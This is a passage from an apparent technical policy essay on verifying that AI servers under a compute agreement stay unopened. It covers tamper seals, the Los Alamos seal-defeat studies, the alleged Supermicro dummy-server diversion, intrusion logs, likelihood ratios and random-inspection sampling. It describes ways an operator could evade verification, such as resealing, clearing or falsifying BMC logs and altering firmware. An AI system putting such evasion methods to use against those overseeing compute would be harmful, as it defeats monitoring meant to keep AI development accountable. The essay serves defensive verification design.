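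On a rack like the NVL72, the position of a seal matters as much as its quality. A seal across a tray's cover would stay intact if someone pulled out the whole tray and installed it elsewhere. A seal between the front of the tray and the rack frame would break, revealing a removal that a lid switch misses. Seals on the rack's doors would cover all 18 compute trays, but any repair inside would break them. If each tray needed two repairs a year, someone would have to reseal the doors 36 times a year, or about every ten days.

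### Why the protocol matters more than the seal

Roger Johnston spent years defeating seals with the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The team defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing it, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Unlike defeating a lock or a safe, this is "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware", according to the laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006).

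Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, argues that no seal is best for every use and none is undefeatable. The right choice depends on factors such as the adversary, the container, the training of the staff and the consequences of failure. He also warns that makers, vendors and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

An inspector who seals a server in January and returns in March needs to know that the seal on the lid is the same one. A printed number helps, but someone could print the same number on another seal. A random pattern, such as glitter set in varnish, is harder to copy because even the person who applied it couldn't place the flakes the same way again.

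The inspector also needs a record of which seal went on which server, exactly where and when, preferably with photographs. The verifier has to keep this record, because an operator who kept it could fit a new seal and change the seal number in the record.

In March the inspector compares the seal with the photographs and with an unused seal of the same type. This takes training on that product, because the signs of a careful removal can be slight and vary by type of seal. DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it* reproduces the Los Alamos team's list of myths about seals, including that a good seal needs little effort or training, that only experts can easily defeat one, and that seals with electronic readers need no manual inspection.

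Finally, the verifier has to control the spare seals, because an operator with a supply of genuine ones only needs to forge the number on the seal. The inspector should count the unused seals and take away every used one, including those that tore during application.

Repairs make this control difficult. If a quarter of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run had required opening a case, technicians would have broken about two seals a day. A verifier would then have to station an inspector nearby or let the operator's technicians apply replacement seals. The second option is cheaper, but it gives the operator a supply of spare seals. A compromise might be to leave repaired machines switched off until the next inspection, if the operator can do without them for that long.

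A calculation shows how much the inspector's skill matters. Suppose a site has 5,000 sealed trays, the operator has secretly opened and resealed 50 of them, and the inspector examines 500 at random. Each of the 50 has a one-in-ten chance of examination. If the inspector recognizes half of the resealed trays that come up, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)^50 = 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

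If the inspector recognizes only one in 20 counterfeits, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. An operator who opened a single tray, perhaps to extract an attestation key, would face only a 5% risk even from the better inspector. As with erased logs, the risks may not be independent from tray to tray, and an operator with a counterfeit that always passes faces no risk however many trays the inspector examines.

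### What the seal tests found

The Los Alamos team tried to measure how hard seals are to defeat. By the time of Johnston's *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005), it had studied tamper detection for 13 years and assessed hundreds of seals and cargo security programs.

One of its papers, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covers 79 types of seal without electronics, some in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. The team learned to defeat all 79 with quick, low-tech methods. Price was a poor guide to security. The team thought small, cheap changes could greatly improve many of the seals.

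Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, extended the count to 94 seals, this time including electronic ones, and their team defeated them all. Private companies had developed some of the seals and the US government others, and most were in widespread use. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, reported a more thorough assessment of 198 additional seals.

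A count of defeated seals shows that someone with skill and practice can get past a type of seal, but not how often an ordinary inspector with a photograph and a flashlight would notice the tampering. Still, the tests model a suspected operator better than a thief, because an operator can buy the same product, practice on as many samples as it likes and then work on its own servers without interruption.

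The team still sees value in seals, and its list of myths includes the idea that they have none because all of them can be defeated. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced some of the team's results, it likewise described seals as one part of a security program that doesn't automatically fail when they do. For AI servers, the tests are a good reason not to let a verification system depend on seals alone, which is also Cankaya's position.

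These tests are now decades old, and makers have changed their products since. None of the tests involved labels on the warm metal lid of a server that technicians slide in and out of a rack. Before choosing a seal, a verifier should hire a team to attack that exact product on that kind of server, then have its own inspectors try to identify which samples the team opened. The inspectors' results would give the detection rate needed for the calculation above.

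### New Jersey's voting machines

Election officials have a problem similar to an AI operator's. They keep the voting machines and apply the seals themselves, but they need outsiders to believe that nobody has tampered with anything.

In 2004, Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel watched a New Jersey polling place close and saw plastic strap seals on the cartridges that held the votes. Poll workers were supposed to copy each seal's serial number into the official report. Appel writes in *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, a post for the Princeton research center CITP, that his colleague Ed Felten later obtained dozens of these reports, and that workers had forgotten to record the numbers in about half of them. Without the number, nobody could check whether a strap was the original or a replacement.

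In 2008, Appel gave a court a report on New Jersey's voting machines, and the judge asked the state how it would secure them. The state's answer, according to CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*, was to add more seals. For the November election, officials added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a security screw cap to the existing plastic strap. Johnston and Garcia had already found all of these general types of seal easy to defeat.

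New Jersey went through six sets of seals on its voting machines, according to CTVotersCount's *NJ chain of custody*. Appel concluded in *Security Seals on Voting Machines* that the state's protocols for using them had been "not at all effective". Switching to different seals did little to fix the problem of missing seal numbers, and an extra seal helps only if someone records it and knows how to examine it.

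The 50% figure isn't a forecast for AI servers, because poll workers do this job a few times a year at the end of a very long day, while a verifier could employ full-time inspectors. But a data center operator controls its building all year and has more time alone with the machines than someone trying to alter an election normally would.

Appel (2011), in *Why seals can't secure elections*, also argues that the parties and the public must be able to train witnesses to detect tampering with the particular seals in use, and to debate whether the protocol works. He doubted that this was practical and knew of nobody who had tried it. It may be easier for the two sides to an AI agreement, because they have fewer people to train. Each side could receive samples of the seal, including some that a skilled team had opened and closed again. Keeping the protocol secret from the operator would be pointless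 anyway, since the operator can watch the inspectors work.

### The dummy servers

The most relevant recent evidence about labels on AI servers comes from a criminal case. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a US server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The prosecutors did not name or charge the company, but Supermicro has publicly acknowledged the connection, as *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts.

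The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user. Its shipping contractor then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

To deceive the server maker's compliance team, which checked where its products went, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real machines. Some of the replicas were on display for an audit by the maker in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again. According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number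 stickers and attach them to the boxes and replicas, then repacking the replicas in the maker's own boxes.

Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the stickers came off the real servers, but the Justice Department does not say this. The department describes an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection but does not claim that it worked. The scale is also unclear. Both Justice Department releases mention thousands of replicas, but an FBI official quoted in the parallel release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, mentions "hundreds of servers".

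The auditors may have been as weak a point as the stickers. KION, a California broadcaster, reports that according to the indictment, one auditor was away from the warehouse enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, and Sun brought him photographs and videos of the replicas. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had room for all its servers.

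In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027. Despite the plea, press reports still attribute the details about the replicas to the indictment, so those details remain allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains a fugitive.

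Liaw's trial is now due in March 2027. Rubenfeld (2026) reports in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the delay followed news that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro. In August, Supermicro said its internal investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that an internal review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the scheme was allegedly under way at the time. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases.

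If the allegations are true, the stickers failed because an ordinary serial-number sticker is an identification label and isn't designed to break when someone moves it. An inspector who compares the number on a box with the number on an invoice has checked the sticker but not the contents. A proper seal would have been harder to move, though the Los Alamos results suggest that it wouldn't have stopped a well-funded group for long.

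Labels can also disguise a real product. In a separate case, prosecutors charged a New York resident with hiring workers to replace the NVIDIA labels on chips with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that an undercover agent watched the relabeling in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and that agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

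An electronic test could easily have exposed the replicas, because a non-working copy has no BMC that responds and no root-of-trust chip that can sign a random number. An inspector could have picked 20 boxes, plugged in the contents and compared the signing keys with a list from the maker. If half of the boxes had held replicas, the chance that all 20 held real servers would have been about one in a million. The inspector has to choose the boxes and be present for the test, because photographs from the buyer would prove as little as they allegedly did in this case.

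### How a seal and a switch fail differently

A verifier can read an intrusion log from another country, but has to trust the electronics that wrote it. A seal doesn't depend on those electronics, but a broken seal goes undetected until an inspector visits.

A log entry also gives the hour and minute when the case was opened, if the clock was right. If an inspector finds a torn seal in March, the case could have been opened on any day since the January visit. The exact time helps the inspector check the operator's explanation, because a repair booking that matches a log entry at 02:10 on 3 February is much more convincing than one that only falls between the two visits.

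Seals make large-scale cheating harder. An administrator can clear the logs of 500 servers with a short program. To reseal 500 servers, people have to work on each one by hand and get every seal number and position right, and more people will know about the cheating. This makes little difference to an operator who wants to open only one server.

An attacker who wants to hide that the case was opened has to defeat both the seal and the switch, and leave their evidence consistent. The table shows what a verifier might find on a server with a seal across the lid and a switch under it.

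| Seal | Intrusion log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | No opening | Nobody opened the server, or someone defeated both |
| Broken or replaced | No opening | Accidental damage to the seal, or an opening that the switch missed or someone erased from the log |
| Intact | Opening | A faulty switch, or someone opened the lid and restored the seal |
| Broken or replaced | Opening | A repair, if the booking agrees with both, or an undeclared opening |

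The middle two rows are useful because the seal and the log disagree. An operator who bypasses the switch but tears the seal leaves a mismatch, as does an operator who restores the seal perfectly but forgets that the BMC has already sent an alert. Defeating both takes different skills and probably different people, since an administrator who can clear a log may not be good at replacing seals. But innocent faults also produce mismatches. A site where cables often snag the seals and switches often work loose would have so many mismatches that one caused by tampering could pass as routine.

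Both the seal and the intrusion switch are easiest to defeat during a declared repair, when a technician has permission to break the seal and can reach the switch, and the case will get a new seal afterwards. The inspector should therefore repeat the test opening after every repair and apply the new seal only once that opening appears in the log.

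## How much should a clean record count as evidence that a server stayed closed?

Suppose an inspector returns to a server in March and finds a clean record, with no unexplained opening in the sensor state or the log since January. Perhaps nobody opened the server without permission, or someone did and left no trace. The inspector can weigh these possibilities by comparing how often the record would be clean if someone had opened the server without permission and if nobody had.

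### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of a clean record if the server stayed closed ÷ chance of a clean record if someone opened it

"Opened" here means opened without being declared, because a repair that matches its booking leaves the record clean. If the ratio is 1, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the server was opened, so it provides no evidence. Otherwise, the verifier multiplies the odds it would have given before reading the record by the ratio.

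In this illustrative example, the verifier initially believes there is a 10% chance that someone opened the server, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it stayed closed. A closed server has a clean record 95% of the time, and a loose switch or similar fault causes a false alarm the other 5%. A careless intruder, who doesn't know about the switch, leaves a clean record only 10% of the time. A clean record is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5 times as likely if the server stayed closed, which raises the odds to 9 × 9.5 = 85.5 to 1. The chance that someone opened the server falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

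A capable operator who opens the server might still leave a clean record 90% of the time. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. A clean record lowers the chance of an opening only from 10% to about 9.5%, which gives the verifier almost no evidence that the server stayed closed.

| Chance that an opening leaves a clean record | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an opening, after starting at 10% |
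|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 9.5% |

Switches with fewer false alarms would hardly help against the capable operator. Even if closed servers always had clean records, the ratio would rise only to 1.11. The verifier can make a clean record stronger evidence only by making openings harder to hide.

An unexplained opening in the log is stronger evidence than a clean record. In the same example, such an entry would raise the chance of a real opening from 10% to 67% if the only possible intruder were careless, and to 18% if the only possible intruder were the capable operator.

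A verifier often won't know which kind of intruder to expect. If both are equally likely, half of all openings leave a clean record, and a clean record lowers the chance that the server was opened to 5.5%. But the capable operator accounts for nine-tenths of that remaining chance, because the careless intruder would probably have left a trace.

### Where the numbers could come from

The starting figure of 10% depends on what the verifier thinks of the operator's motives, so two rival governments would not agree on it. They could agree on the likelihood ratio, though, because they can measure parts of it. Supervised test openings show how often an ordinary opening goes unrecorded. To estimate how often a capable operator could hide an opening, the verifier would have to hire a skilled team to open servers and try to conceal having done so.

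A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the team opens 20 servers and fails to hide any opening, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), so the verifier could claim a ratio of at least 0.95 ÷ 0.14, or about 7. Even that ratio may be too high, because Cankaya warns that an attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas and use only the methods that worked, so the hired team would need the same time to practice.

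Some proposals would detect AI training from a site's power consumption. Ansari found no published study of how often this raises false alarms, and thinks regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on it. Regulators likewise need error rates for intrusion records.

The inspector can multiply the ratios from separate pieces of evidence if they fail independently. Suppose the inspector also finds an intact seal, and half of secretly opened servers would pass that check. The seal's ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and the combined ratio for the capable operator is about 2, which lowers the chance of an opening to 5.2%. The inspector can't do the same with the sensor state and the log on one BMC, because someone who can falsify one can probably falsify the other.

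### How many honest openings to expect

A verifier who watches a whole data center will see many openings that are ordinary repairs. Published studies of AI clusters mostly count failures, which are more common than openings. The table scales the published rates to a site with 10,000 servers.

| Cluster | What the study counted | Published rate | Per day for 10,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, larger research cluster | Failures of larger jobs | 6.50 per 1,000 server-days | 65 |
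| Meta, smaller research cluster | Failures of larger jobs | 2.34 per 1,000 server-days | 23 |
| 63 servers with NVIDIA B200 accelerators | Failure events | 17 in 55 days | 49 |
| IBM's Vela | Servers that crashed | 2% a month, 5% at worst | 7, or 16 at worst |

The Meta figures come from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024). The B200 figures come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers a months-long training run. The Vela figures come from *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024).

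Many failures don't require anyone to touch the server. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) reports that at large AI clusters, software usually tries to diagnose and fix a server before a person does. Of the 17 events that Lablup recorded, ten had error codes for which NVIDIA recommends a reset or restart. If that fixed all ten, at most seven needed a technician. At that rate, a site with 10,000 servers would have at most about 20 such events a day.

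IBM's figure is probably the closest to a rate of physical repairs. The main cause of the crashes was a failure of the board that holds the accelerators, and someone then had to remove the system for repair or replacement, usually by the vendor. At 2% a month, the calculation is

10,000 × 0.02 ÷ 30.4 days = 6.6 repairs a day, or about 600 in three months.

There could be more openings than repairs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs at Google, where a machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. After each failed round of tests, a technician reseats or replaces the parts identified by the diagnosis, and the tests start again. One repair may therefore involve opening the machine several times, a few hours or days apart. IBM's count also leaves out accelerators that failed without crashing the server, and those may need replacing too.

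The failure rate also changes a lot over time. On Meta's larger cluster it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year, partly because engineers added health checks that found previously uncounted problems. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a small language model, reports that engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by working on recurring faults. A verifier who treated a jump in openings as a sign of cheating would often be wrong.

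Individual servers differ as much as sites do. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job. A server opened five times in a quarter may just be faulty, but frequent repairs would also make it easier to hide an opening made for tampering.

### Openings without a repair ticket

There are about 600 honest repairs a quarter, so the useful signal is an opening with no matching repair ticket, rather than an opening alone.

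Suppose each repair involves one opening, and the operator also secretly opens five servers in the same quarter without hiding the openings from the log. Fewer than 1% of the 605 openings are then violations. If 98% of the legitimate openings match a repair ticket, the verifier has to investigate 12 legitimate mismatches and the five violations, so about 29% of the cases are violations. If only 90% match, there are 60 legitimate mismatches and the share falls to 8%. Careful repair records may therefore help the verifier more than a better switch.

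A false alarm rate that seems harmless for one server can be a problem at a large site. In the earlier example, 5% of closed servers failed to produce a clean record. At a site with 10,000 closed servers, that means 500 to explain. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives among the design goals for their own system, and lid sensors used at this scale would also need a low false positive rate.

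#### What should count as a match

Accepting any opening of a server that has an open ticket would be far too generous, because tickets can stay open for days. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), a paper about a network card that Meta designed, reports that repairs took an average of 126 hours for Meta's card and 198 hours for a vendor's card. If other repairs take as long, and 6.6 tickets are filed each day, then 35 to 55 servers at the site have an open ticket at any moment. Anyone could open one of those servers without being investigated, and this would remain true for more than five days on average.

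A better rule would require the technician to notify the verifier just before lifting the lid and again when the visit ends. An hour-long visit would then explain only openings within that hour, even if the ticket stays open for a week. The first notice should arrive before the opening, because an operator can write a plausible ticket afterwards for any opening in the log.

The stated cause of a repair is less helpful. *From ASIC to Fleet* reports that automated diagnosis identified the true cause of network card problems 49% of the time for Meta's card and 31% for the vendor's. A technician will often open a server for one part and replace another, so a verifier who treated every such mismatch as suspicious would waste a lot of time. Wen and colleagues report more than 95% precision for Google's newer system, so diagnosis may improve.

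Test results and parts records are better checks. At Google, each repair action follows a failed test, and the repair ends with a passed one. An operator who hid an extra opening among the repairs would have to invent a round of tests to go with it. If most failed accelerator boards go back to the vendor, as they did at IBM, the verifier can also compare the operator's repair tickets with the vendor's return records.

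#### Repairs without an opening

The verifier should also look for repair tickets that have no matching log entry. If a technician replaced a memory module on Tuesday and the log shows no opening that day, the switch is broken, someone has bypassed it, the technician unplugged the server first, or someone has altered the log. Routine repairs therefore test the sensor without extra work. If all 600 repairs in a quarter appear in the logs, the verifier can be 95% confident that ordinary repairs go unrecorded less than 0.5% of the time.

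This makes a simple bypass harder for the operator to hide. If a server's switch no longer works, the log will show no opening at its next declared repair, unless someone restores the switch first or adds a false entry.

Some mismatches will still have innocent causes. Technicians open the wrong server in a crowded rack, clocks drift, and an urgent repair may start before anyone files a notice. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms. They should also agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of error or malice. For an unexplained opening, the steps might be a written explanation, then camera footage of the aisle, and finally an inspection of the server.

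#### Doing without daily repairs

The two sides could avoid most of this work by banning repairs between inspections. Microsoft's Natick project ran servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed, where nobody could reach them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that less than 1% of the servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. It probably helped that the capsule contained nitrogen and that nobody was there to bump into equipment or pull cables.

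AI servers fail more often. If 2% a month dropped out and nobody repaired them, 22% would be out of service after a year and 38% after two. But IBM kept about 10% of its servers as spares, which would cover five months of failures at that rate. A site could leave broken servers closed and repair them all in a supervised session every three months. About 6% would be out of service by the end of each quarter, and about 3% on average. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase is a significant burden above 1 to 2% in typical cases, and above 5% where regulations require the measure. Any opening between sessions would then be a violation, and the verifier could ignore the ticket system.

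### Choosing which servers to inspect

An inspector can find altered servers without any logs by choosing servers at random. If 1% of the servers at a very large site were altered, each random choice would have a 99% chance of missing them. The inspector needs enough choices, n, that the chance of missing them every time falls to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

Inspecting 299 servers therefore finds at least one altered server with 95% probability. If a site has 10,000 servers and 100 were altered, inspecting 294 is enough, because nobody inspects the same server twice.

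This calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every altered server they examine. If they recognize only half, they need to examine 598 servers. They also need to examine many more if the operator alters fewer servers. Even if they recognize every altered server, they have to examine 2,588 of 10,000 servers when ten are altered, and 9,500 when only one is.

Inspectors can reduce this work by using logs to decide where to look. In the same example, 100 of the 10,000 servers have been altered, and we still assume that 5% of the closed ones have an unexplained opening in the log. The inspectors choose at random among the servers with unexplained openings.

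| How often an opening leaves a clean record | Servers with an unexplained opening | Altered servers among them | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 585 | 90 | 18 |
| 90% | 505 | 10 | 130 |
| Always | 495 | 0 | No number is enough |

In the middle row, a capable operator defeats the sensor nine times out of ten. A clean record is then almost no evidence that any single server stayed closed, but the sensor can still cut the number of inspections by more than half, because the operator in the example altered 100 servers and made a mistake on ten of them.

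The last row shows that if the operator hides every opening, inspectors who rely only on the logs will examine nothing but false alarms. An operator could also add false openings to the logs of thousands of honest servers to keep the inspectors busy. The verifier should therefore keep a full random sample of 299 servers and use the logs to choose additional ones.

### Does scale help the verifier or the operator?

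People could reasonably disagree about whether such weak sensors are worth having. One argument for them is that they make cheating harder, because an operator who alters thousands of servers must falsify thousands of records and make each one match the repair tickets, the seals and the power records. Cankaya adds that the operator must get past every layer of defense at once, on every attempt. Small risks add up here, as they did in the earlier example of 50 openings. If the operator has a one in 1,000 chance of making a mistake on each server, the chance of at least one mistake across 1,000 servers is about 63%.

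The opposing view is that an operator who controls the firmware can falsify every log at once, so these risks aren't independent. Falsified logs may then make the verifier feel safer than it would with no logs.

Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence as enough against physical attacks, but they want their system to resist non-invasive attacks because those scale to many devices. An attacker has to open a server physically but can falsify the BMC's log to hide the opening using only software.

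The times here are rough and illustrative. An operator might spend ten hours writing a script that clears the logs, which could then be used on any number of servers. If the verifier keeps copies of the logs, the operator could instead bypass each switch by hand, which might take five minutes a server, or 83 hours for 1,000 servers. Altered firmware might take 1,000 hours to develop and almost no time per server after that, so it would take less time than the bypass only beyond 12,000 servers.

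A mistake in altered firmware appears on every server that runs it. The people behind iLOBleed, for example, left the wrong login page in theirs. An operator who alters the firmware on a large share of its servers also makes random inspection more likely to find it. If 20% of the BMCs run altered firmware, inspectors who read the flash chips of 14 random servers have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered BMC. They would have to disconnect each server as soon as they choose it, because the operator could restore the approved firmware over the network within minutes.

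The harm from false assurance depends on what the verifier does next. A verifier that wrongly assumes a careless intruder will estimate a 1.2% chance that the server was opened, when the evidence supports 9.5%. If it then cuts its random inspections from 299 to 60 to save money, its chance of finding a 1% violation drops from 95% to 45%. If it keeps all 299 inspections, weak sensors can waste its time and money but can't reduce its chance of finding a violation. The cost argument seems right as long as the verifier treats a clean log from a capable operator as nearly worthless and never as a reason to inspect less.

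### A minimal configuration for existing servers

Harack and colleagues consider all verification tools imperfect and recommend combining them so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. The table lists what a verifier could ask for on servers that already have an intrusion switch. None of it requires designing new hardware.

| Request | Against an outsider | Against a dishonest employee | Against the operator |
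|---|---|---|---|
| Test openings of 299 random servers, with and without power | Shows that the switches would register a break-in | Same | Reveals missing or disabled switches, but only on that day |
| Manual re-arming, logging left on, no clearing between readings | Keeps the warning visible after the lid is closed | Works if technicians have no BMC login | Makes clearing the log a violation, but doesn't prevent it |
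| A read-only account, and a copy of each event sent to the verifier | Adds little to the owner's own alerts | Preserves a copy the employee can't erase | Preserves events that reach the verifier, but not ones the BMC never sends |
| A notice before each repair visit, checked against the log in both directions | A break-in has no notice | Unauthorized openings stand out | Forces the operator to invent a repair or hide the opening |
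| Signed BMC firmware that refuses old versions | Blocks most lasting implants | Same | Makes it harder to falsify all the logs at once, if the maker is independent |
| Numbered seals, with the spares held by the verifier | Shows a break-in at the next inspection | Same | Adds work by hand on every server |
| 299 random inspections a year, plus servers with unexplained openings | Unlikely to find a single break-in | Same | 95% chance of finding a 1% violation |

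If a verifier tests a sample of 299 switches and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the switches at the site are faulty, without opening the other 9,701 servers.

An owner who fears only burglars and dishonest staff could stop at the repair notices in the table, since the measures up to that point are mostly settings and paperwork. A domestic regulator dealing with a cooperative company might do the same and add a few inspections. Between rival states, random inspections matter most, and the verifier should fund them before anything else in the table. Even with every measure in place, the verifier would probably miss an operator who opened one server to steal an attestation key.

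If an AI server has no lid switch, the verifier can instead check whether the repair notices explain each time a tray lost power or its links to other trays. The verifier can then add any tray with an unexplained loss to the inspection list.
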